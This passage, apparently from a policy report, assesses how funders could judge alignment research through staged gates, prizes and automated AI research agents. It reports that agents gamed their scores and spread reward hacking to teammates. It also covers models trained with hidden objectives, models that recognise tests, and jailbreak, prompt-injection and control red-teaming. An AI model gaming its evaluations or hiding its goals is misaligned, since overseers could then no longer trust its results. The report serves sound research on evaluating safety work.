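If SPRIND kept only four teams at the first gate, it would save €16m, and the share going to eliminated teams would fall to 27%. But the jury would then have to drop six of the ten teams after seven months, during which some would still be hiring. SPRIND is in effect paying €16m to give two more teams another eight months, which may well be worthwhile if final results are hard to predict at seven months.

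At the first gate, in February 2027, teams should have early technical evidence for their idea, such as a draft paper, and a model or experimental code suggesting that the idea will improve with more data or computing power. By the second, in October 2027, they should have established whether it does and found "technical secrets" that improve important measures five- to tenfold. The finalists have to build a working prototype and prepare for large investors.

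SPRIND's jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop, so a good team can keep its place when its first idea fails. A team can meet the second-stage milestone by showing that its own idea doesn't work. But it still has to compete for one of three places, and would probably struggle against teams whose ideas had succeeded.

The ten-person jury includes academics, company founders and a senior executive from the software company SAP. It judges each team's approach, work plan, people and economic prospects. The teams' projects differ widely. According to SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), some are building AI for robots, while another is training a model on the internal parameters of other neural networks. This variety protects SPRIND if one approach fails, but it probably also lowers gate reliability.

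SPRIND can partly rely on investors to compare the teams. It encourages teams to raise private money throughout the challenge, and at the end it plans to help each winner raise up to €1bn. Investors can be wrong, but they risk their own money, and their decisions give the jury a second opinion. The prospect of raising up to €1bn also gives the finalists a reason to keep working after the last cut. Neither advantage would apply to alignment teams whose work has no obvious buyer.

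An alignment funder should be wary of copying SPRIND's milestones, which reward teams for finding technical secrets and building proprietary datasets. This makes sense for companies that need an advantage over their rivals, but in alignment it would reward a team for hiding a discovery that could make other companies' systems safer. ARIA's cybersecurity programme, by contrast, requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, even if they keep ownership of the software.

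SPRIND has funded more than 130 teams through staged contests since 2021, and 40 were still competing in May 2026. The other 90 or so include both teams that finished and teams that juries cut. These totals suggest that a public agency can run staged contests repeatedly and attract applicants, but they don't show whether the juries kept the right teams.

### Comparing teams with the latest AI

AI progress could overtake SPRIND's teams, as it overtook ARIA's plan. The teams promise a tenfold improvement over the AI of July 2026, but the challenge doesn't end until the second half of 2028. If ordinary AI systems became three times as efficient each year, they would improve ninefold in two years, and a team that achieved its tenfold gain would be only about 11% ahead.

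Judges of alignment research could make the same mistake if they compared each team only with its own starting point. Suppose a team's deception detector catches 60% of lies in January and 75% in July. By July, a newly released model catches 78% when simply asked whether a conversation contains a lie, while the best model in January caught 50%. A second team has improved only from 35% to 45%, but on lies that the new model almost never catches. The second team's work is probably more valuable, because nobody will get the same result by waiting for the next model.

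Running this comparison before each gate would take an engineer a few days. The funder should run it, since a team has little reason to look for the strongest rival to its own method. The first team's detector might still deserve funding if it works differently from the rival method. A company may not want to rely on one AI model to judge whether another is lying, especially if both were trained on similar data.

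## Whether judges can tell good alignment research

Judges can compare a deception detector with the latest AI model because both produce a score. Much alignment research doesn't produce one, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether anyone can reliably recognise good work. If judges can't, gates and prizes may mostly reward research that looks good.

### The argument that nobody can tell

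John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes the pessimistic case by comparing alignment with cancer research. He thinks a lot of the money for cancer research goes to useless work, but the field still makes progress because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. He argues that alignment has no equivalent test to show which research works.

Wentworth also argues that a field's typical researchers, not its best ones, determine which ideas spread. A sudden large increase in funding would attract people whose projects are only nominally about alignment. They would soon outnumber everyone else and become the experts funders consult. Good research might continue, but outsiders couldn't find it. Wentworth would rather alignment had no public funding, partly for this reason and partly because public money might speed up AI capabilities.

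The best part of the argument applies even when judges measure accurately. Wentworth thinks the most dangerous problems are the ones with poor feedback, because people tend to notice and fix the others anyway. A gate that worked well for measurable problems could therefore do harm by drawing researchers away from those that are hard to measure.

Machine-learning researchers can test their programs, and mathematicians can check each other's proofs. It is much harder to check whether the mathematics in an alignment paper, even if correct, has anything to do with how real AI systems behave. This weakens critics' comparisons with machine learning, a huge field with plenty of public money, and with mathematics, where France's many publicly funded posts have helped it win a large share of the Fields Medals. The critics' argument that private funders also judge mostly by superficial signs is stronger.

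### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are harder to judge than others. He was asking whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which would require someone to evaluate their work, but the same categories apply to work by human teams.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear quantitative measure | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
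| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, which experts interpret | Finding out which parts of a model's internal activity cause a behaviour |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | The original proposal that AI systems debate each other to help a human judge supervise them |

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science, and that a lot of alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as biology. The record is weaker for conceptual research, where philosophers and futurists can disagree for decades with no experiment to settle the matter.

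Research can move between these categories. When researchers proposed debate in 2018, nobody could test it properly, but models have since become capable enough for experiments. So judges might have no good way to assess an idea at the first gate, but a fairly good way to assess it two years later.

One reply to Carlsmith is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. In neuroscience, some published figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers are around one millisecond, and others are around ten. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both figures, because one experiment likely measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption. A deception detector could likewise score well every time because it recognises the style of the lies in the test.

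Carlsmith answers that once someone suggests such an explanation, an experiment can usually check it. That is a reasonable defence of empirical research, but it means judges at a gate need time to look for other explanations and money to test them. As with NIST's encryption schemes, judges can often confirm a flaw but can't rule out others.

### Whether a funder can write a good target

Advocates of prizes hope to avoid much of this by defining success in advance. If the funder does that well enough, anyone can enter and the judges don't need good taste. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, asked what alignment result would deserve a $1bn prize. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought funders would be keen to offer one if somebody designed it well.

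The target would need to address the hardest parts of alignment and still make sense to researchers from other fields. Karnofsky thought very little existing research did both, and he knew of fewer than ten people who were trying to compare research agendas explicitly.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quickly studied the idea later that year. In the best case, a large prize would attract brilliant people who had never worked on alignment. The study's middle estimate was about 175,000 extra hours of research, or $5,700 an hour for a $1bn prize. That would be a fair price for an answer worth $1bn, but Rethink Priorities concluded that the main obstacle was finding a question whose answer was worth that much. It noted that successful prizes have often been for engineering problems with a clear endpoint.

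OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, is enthusiastic about prizes but ranks research areas by how precisely a funder could specify success. Hardware for verifying what AI chips are doing comes first. AI control, limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, ranks around the middle. A control prize could go to whoever uses a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions. The supervisor would have to meet a minimum success rate and stay within a computing budget.

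OscarD is pessimistic about writing a detailed target for alignment itself, and suggests that a varied panel of researchers could instead decide when someone has solved it. OscarD and Wentworth therefore largely agree on how hard the core of the problem is, and differ more on whether the measurable parts are worth funding.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a very small non-profit, ran a contest that tried to make theoretical research easier to judge. The contest was on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may contain information showing that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video thinks it is still there. ARC wanted a way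 to train a "reporter" that would answer questions using that information instead of predicting what the person would believe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to describe a situation in which each proposed method would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. A proposal could win $50,000 if it contained a promising idea that ARC hadn't considered, or if ARC needed a new idea to break it. Judges therefore had to answer a fairly narrow question, even though they couldn't run an experiment.

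The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight of the 25 first-round entrants shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, but none of $50,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

ARC admitted that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes. For example, some entrants proposed penalising a reporter for using too many parts of the AI system's internal activity. ARC could break these proposals with a counterexample that was technically different from one it had already published but had the same structure, so it was unclear whether they had earned a prize. Most of them included other ideas that settled the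 question. Judges who have this much trouble applying their own rule would probably find it harder to rank ten different research programmes.

The entries were also much less varied than their number suggests. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and about 90% fell into a handful of families. But *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

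ARC found a counterexample to every family of proposals. It later turned to a more mathematical question about when to assume that quantities are independent, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. But the idea behind the largest family of winning proposals looks better now. In these proposals, the reporter had to give answers that would help a second AI system, usually to guess the first system's internal activity. ARC objected that the reporter could pass on this information through its choice of words, or by making up details that nobody could check.

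Four years later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described a tool that works on a similar principle, though the contest may not have influenced it. One model describes another model's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, but Anthropic already uses the tool to check new models before release.

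ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and the 2026 tool doesn't meet that standard. A funder who wanted something useful within four years would still have had good reason to back this family of methods. Judges at a gate need to know whether they are looking for worst-case performance or usefulness within a few years, because the rankings could be quite different.

A later contest covered two other theoretical problems: how to build AI systems that accept correction, and how to stop them learning the wrong goal from their training. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, it received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Thane Ruthenis won money in both this contest and ARC's. The two sets of judges may have recognised the same talent or had similar tastes.

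### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 had a target that was much easier to measure. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and the organisers wanted tasks on which larger ones did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers judged the 99 entries. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered.

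The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to make sure entrants hadn't just found quirks of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because an entrant could otherwise have faked the effect by marking wrong answers as correct. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

| Prize | Number offered | Value of each | Number awarded |
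|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 1 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Second | Up to 5 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Third | Up to 10 | $5,000 | 11 |

The organisers paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. They withheld the larger prizes mainly because entrants hadn't shown convincingly that the failures would have serious real-world consequences. The tasks were fairly easy to score, but judges still had to rely on opinion to decide how important they were.

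The contest had two rounds, and nobody was cut between them. Entrants in the first round received feedback and results from several families of models, and could improve their work and enter again. The organisers awarded four prizes in the first round and seven in the second. A staged programme could also use an early review to give entrants feedback and let them improve their work.

The trends didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that even larger models improved on many of the tasks, although four kept getting worse under the standard test. The improvement was often modest, and the largest model frequently did no better than the smallest. But GPT-4 later did well on several of the winning tasks and got nearly everything right on one, a set of simple algebra problems with misleading examples.

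This is a serious warning for alignment judges. The organisers had taken sensible precautions, and the results were reproducible on the models available when the contest ran. But the direction of the trend was a poor guide to results on larger models, and a gate for alignment methods would depend on that kind of prediction.

One winning task, on prompt injection, tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in text that it had been told only to process. Prompt injection has since become a serious security problem for AI systems that read web pages and email. The task won the same $5,000 as one about rounding numbers, which suggests that the judges couldn't tell how much more prompt injection would matter.

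### How often expert panels agree

Neither contest had a second panel judge the same entries, so there is no direct measure of how consistent the judges were. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two committees independently review the same research papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 submissions. In a larger repeat in 2021, they disagreed on 23% of papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

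If the committees' scores follow a bell curve, this much disagreement implies a correlation of about 0.55 between them. This measures agreement, not gate reliability (ρ). But if the two committees make independent errors, neither can have a ρ above the square root of 0.55, which is 0.74. They would reach that limit only if the average opinion of a very large number of committees matched final value perfectly. If that average has a correlation of 0.6 with final value, which is only a guess, ρ is about 0.44 (0.74 × 0.6).

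Averaging two independent panels would raise this from 0.44 to about 0.51, which could be a cheap improvement for a programme about to hand out several million pounds.

Panels disagree more about which few candidates are best than about which should pass a lenient cut. Suppose two panels whose scores have a correlation of 0.55 each choose from a large field. If each chooses the top 60%, about 75% of their choices will match, but if each chooses the top 10%, only about 36% will match. In the £20m programme described earlier, judges keep six of ten teams at the first gate, which is much safer than picking one winner.

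The 2014 papers' later citations support this. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers. Among the rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations, so the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

Health-grant reviewers seem to agree more across the full range of applications than among strong ones alone. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) found no measurable agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of the 25 NIH grant applications they assessed. However, all of the applications had eventually won funding, so the differences between them were probably small. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva et al., 2021) showed that agreement can easily fall to zero when a study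 includes only strong proposals, and estimated reliability at above 0.6 across the full range of applications.

The teams in a staged alignment programme would resemble Pier's sample more than the full range of applicants, because the programme would have rejected the weak applicants before the work began. Judges who chose the teams well could still rank them badly six months later, unless the work had revealed large new differences between them.

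Reviewers' scores seem to somewhat predict a grant's results. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for applicants' records. But citations are a doubtful measure of value in alignment, since researchers can cite each other's work for years without making any AI system safer.

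None of these figures refutes Wentworth. If a field's typical researchers all preferred the same kind of useless work, two panels of them would agree closely. Agreement sets an upper limit on gate reliability but can't show how close the judges are to that limit.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by creating a problem whose answer they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's errors. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

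The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Nobody needed a panel to decide which teams had succeeded. But because the three teams with more access all succeeded, the exercise is better evidence about the value of access than about the teams' skill. At a downselection gate, every team would need the same access for the ranking to be a good measure of skill.

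Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later version of this exercise in which an AI agent investigated the model. Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data. Without that data, an agent with the new tool identified the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of examining the model's internal activity.

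This is progress, and a test with no known answer couldn't have shown it so clearly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report details that show how easily such a test could produce a different ranking. When agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and the new tool gave no benefit. The tool's results also depended on which part of the model it read. The researchers chose a part where earlier work had found relevant activity, a hint that someone investigating a new model wouldn't have. A version that read a later part didn't mention the scoring system at all.

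Grading the agents' reports also took some judgement. The researchers found that an earlier marking scheme gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the scheme until the AI grader agreed with them. They then applied the final scheme to every report. The added clause seems reasonable, but in a contest it would favour teams that study a model's internal activity. A funder should decide how to weigh different kinds of evidence before it sees any entries.

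Luck is another problem when success is this rare. If one team's tool finds a hidden objective in 13% of attempts and another's in 3%, the better tool will still find nothing in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Reliably separating a tool that succeeds 15% of the time from one that succeeds 12% of the time would take roughly 2,000 attempts with each. Judges could tell a good tool from a bad one with relatively few attempts, but often couldn't rank two good ones.

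Known-answer tests also become less useful after publication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an AI investigator that had no information about the 2025 exercise. A programme with two gates would need new hidden objectives for each one. It should also include some models with no hidden objective, because otherwise a tool that always reported one would look better than it is.

Other tests from 2026 cover different kinds of hidden knowledge. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to find the secret trigger for a model's unusual behaviour. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to keep a secret word. It found that training a tool to read these models' internal activity could give the tool blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist. A team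 that practised heavily on one kind of secret before a gate might therefore end up with a worse tool.

Some tests can use known answers that nobody had to plant. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by people with nine different native languages to test whether descriptions of a model's internal activity would reveal a writer's native language. The researchers also asked the model directly, with 32 wordings, to check that the knowledge was really hidden. Tests like this reduce the risk that a tool works only on artificial secrets, although knowing someone's native language is very different from planning to deceive.

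### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks, can give judges a precise score that measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) used results from many language models to compute a general capability score, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

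A team could therefore improve its truthfulness score just by switching to a better model. Giving every team the same model removes most of this problem. Judges could also check whether a method improves general capability about as much as it improves safety. If it does, it may not be doing much for safety in particular.

Newer tests are better in this respect. In Anthropic's 2026 exercise, the same AI investigator examined the same model with different tools, so a more capable investigator couldn't explain the difference in results. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) gives a standard way to score written descriptions of a model's internal activity. One part measures how well a reader can answer questions about the original text using only the description. Another checks the description's claims against the text. Judges can then tell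 an informative tool from one that invents plausible details.

Models have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's tool found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned it. These figures are useful for comparing tests but don't measure exactly how often Claude was suspicious. A training method that makes a model better at spotting tests could improve the model's safety score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Judges should therefore include tasks that look as much like ordinary use as possible.

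### Which kinds of work a gate could judge

No one has published measurements of gate reliability for alignment research, so the last column below gives rough guesses based on the contests and review studies above. The guesses apply when judges want to predict usefulness over the next few years, teams are working on the same problem, and the funder pays for proper tests.

| Kind of work | What judges can check | What remains uncertain | Guess at ρ |
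|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding hidden objectives or deception | Success on new models with known answers, and false alarms on ordinary ones | Whether the tool finds problems that nobody planted | 0.5–0.7 |
| AI control | Whether a red team can get harmful actions past the safeguards | Whether a more capable model could | 0.5–0.7 |
| Training methods that reduce bad behaviour | Behaviour on unseen tasks, with the same starting model for every team | Whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise tests | 0.3–0.6 |
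| Experiments on how models work | Whether others can reproduce the results and use them to make correct predictions | Whether the findings matter for safety | 0.3–0.5 |
| Searches for new kinds of failure | Whether the failure is real and appears in several models | How serious it is and whether it will last | 0.2–0.5 |
| Mathematical theory | Whether the proofs are correct | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems | 0.1–0.4 |
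| Threat models and new research agendas | Whether the arguments are clear and answer known objections | Nearly everything else | 0–0.3 |

The guesses for the first two rows would be lower if the funder cared mainly about superintelligence, because judges can only run these tests on current models.

Theory can be easier to judge when a team turns part of it into a prediction. Suppose a team argues that models trained in a certain way will hide their goals more often as they become more capable. At six months, judges could ask for a specific forecast about models of three sizes. By 18 months, they could compare it with the results. A correct forecast wouldn't prove the theory, but it would be better evidence than the team's persuasiveness. Some theoretical work makes no prediction that anyone can test within two years, and judges who ranked it would be relying almost entirely on their existing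 views.

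## Parallel AI agents working on alignment problems

Parallel teams are expensive partly because alignment researchers are scarce. On some problems, a funder can now use AI agents instead, which propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. An hour of an agent's work costs a small fraction of an hour of a researcher's, so a funder can afford many attempts and lose little on those that fail.

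Agents are most useful on problems that a test fixed in advance can score (outcome-gradable problems), because they can try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a panel to judge them. Anthropic researchers published two studies of such agents in 2026.

### Nine agents and two researchers

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if the labels had all been correct. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

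PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels. If the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 agent-hours. Each had its own workspace, but they shared findings and code, and a server scored their predictions. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

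The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic later paid outside researchers, so the agents' work wasn't obviously cheaper than the human work. But the agents worked about seven times as many hours. Neither cost includes the time people spent building the test and the agents' workspace.

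The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so luck probably raised the winning score. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.23 to 0.97.

The study also gives funders a reason to be careful when choosing between proposals. The agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work. Because these attempts are so cheap, a funder can often test an idea instead of asking a panel to predict whether it will work.

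### Whether the best ideas worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best ideas to mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The original scores alone would have given a judge little reason to expect such different results.

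The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise, and they suspect they adapted the idea poorly. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the trial apparently didn't test the 0.97 method. One failed trial is weak evidence against the agents' work in general, but it shows that a high score on small models isn't enough to justify a large award.

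### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider range of problems. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

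The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They then combined the results so that a method scored zero overall if any benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

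For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

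On deception, the size of the agents' advantage depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The two shared a core idea, which was to train the model on its own honest answers so that pressure wouldn't change them. With two days to test and revise that idea, a researcher might have caught up.

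The agents were cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of computing power for training. One human proposal could cost $1,200 before anyone tested it.

Chen and colleagues also reported a larger-scale result that was more encouraging than April's. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of test that produced those figures, and the test covered only ten kinds of failure.

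### Agents that converge on the same ideas

Nine attempts are much less useful than they seem if they are nearly the same. In the April study, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The researchers also ran nine agents with no assigned directions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly than the agents with assigned directions and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human baseline.

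In the earlier model of teams that think alike, assigning directions lowers the correlation r between attempts at almost no cost. Using several AI models may help less than a funder would hope. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how much research ideas in the same area differed from one another. The average difference was 0.554 for AI-generated ideas, only slightly higher (0.570) for ideas from different AI models, and 0.599 for human papers.

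Sharing results can also make agents' approaches more alike. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed 10,000 experiments and found that agents began with different designs but moved towards the same one as they saw what scored well on a shared leaderboard. Later, reserving part of the effort for variety made them explore again.

Giving agents different starting ideas doesn't always help, though. Chen and colleagues describe another test in the appendices to an earlier version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave each of five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea, and repeated this seven times. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. These teams did no better than teams that shared one human idea or had none. Perhaps variety matters less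 when the published methods already work fairly well, since every team read the same literature survey before it started.

Stopping agents from sharing results would keep them more independent, but it might also make them less effective. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the set-up one at a time for sycophancy and compared the best method among the first 150:

| What the agents could use | Share of the safety gap closed |
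|---|---|
| Shared forum, literature review and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature review and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and literature review, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

The forum and the literature review both seem to help, while the internet doesn't seem to. The forum result is consistent with the Navy simulations, where forced sharing also helped. But each row is a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed from each other by more than these rows do.

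The researchers also tried forcing variety by allowing only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse than the ordinary one in simulated conversations. On power seeking, the score didn't change, but the method did much better in conversation. A funder can therefore make agents more original quite cheaply, but can't count on better results.

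### What an early cut would have done

The published progress curves don't show whether an early cut would have kept the eventual winner. Wen and colleagues plot the nine agents separately, but the agents used each other's findings and code throughout. If the researchers had stopped four of them after the first day, the other five couldn't have used anything those four would have discovered later. A different agent might have won, or the same one might have finished with a lower score. Chen and colleagues plot the best score in each team, so their curves don't show which agents a cut would have removed.

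The curves are more useful for deciding when to stop a whole team. Averaged over the ten main runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. In each of two longer runs, 12 agents worked for a week on ten safety problems at once. Some of the problems, such as deception, were also in the main study, and others, such as self-harm and child safety, were new. The first run scored 17.1 after one day and 21.6 at the end. The second scored 20.2 after one day and 38.7 by the third, then stopped improving. Stopping both runs after a day would have left the first with about four-fifths of its final score and the second with just over half.

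Cutting individual agents saves little money. If Wen and colleagues had stopped four of the nine agents a fifth of the way through, they would have saved about $6,000. They could instead have given those agents new directions. They also warn against dropping an idea because of its score alone. An idea can fail because of one bad training setting, which an agent reading the logs could find and fix. Judges of human teams should look for similar fixable failures before cutting a team.

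Even a team's final scores poorly predicted which of its better methods was safest. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the leaderboard in 100 simulated conversations each. An AI judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower ratings meaning safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
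| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Middle-ranked methods were about as safe as the winners. The evidence covers only a few methods for two behaviours, but it suggests that a gate could safely drop the worst attempts, and that keeping only the top one would add little benefit.

Agents also make it affordable to test staged cuts directly. A researcher could run ten teams of five agents with no cut and another ten with a cut after 12 hours, for less than $20,000 in model use plus computing power. Comparing the final results would show how much the cut reduced progress on that problem, but not how human teams respond to the threat of losing their funding.

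### The shortage of good tests

When attempts cost this little, progress depends much more on the quality of the test. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. But each team's winner barely changed the average score on three benchmarks that the team hadn't used.

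Leaving a measure out of the test can also change which method wins. In one of the week-long runs, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6. The researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. If they hadn't decided in advance to measure these refusals, they would have chosen a less useful model.

Their check on general abilities was weaker. For five of the ten behaviours, the reported method lowered the model's instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed. Because the check used only 200 test questions, it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

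Agents in both studies sometimes gamed the score, so people still need to inspect the winning methods. Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate's cheat.

Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. For outcome-gradable problems, this greatly weakens the case for paying ten human teams to look for a solution. In the £20m programme described earlier, one team's first-stage award of £500,000 would pay for more than 25 agent experiments on the scale of the April study. The funder could run some of these experiments first, then pay people to work on the problems the agents couldn't solve.

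The funder could also pay two or three human teams to build separate tests for the same failure. Agents would work against some of the tests, and the funder would score their best methods on the others. This duplication is useful because a method is more convincing if it passes a test its developers never saw. The test builders could still all overlook the same problem, so the funder should choose teams with different ideas about how the failure might occur.

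### Problems that no test can score

The other scarce input is people who can work on problems that have no reliable score. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will give researchers more time for this vaguer and riskier work. A funder might be tempted to give agents this work too, because they are much cheaper.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that using AI agents for alignment research could lead people to release a dangerous AI system while believing it is safe. They think this could happen even if the agents don't sabotage the research, because some tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgement on them is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a far more capable one.

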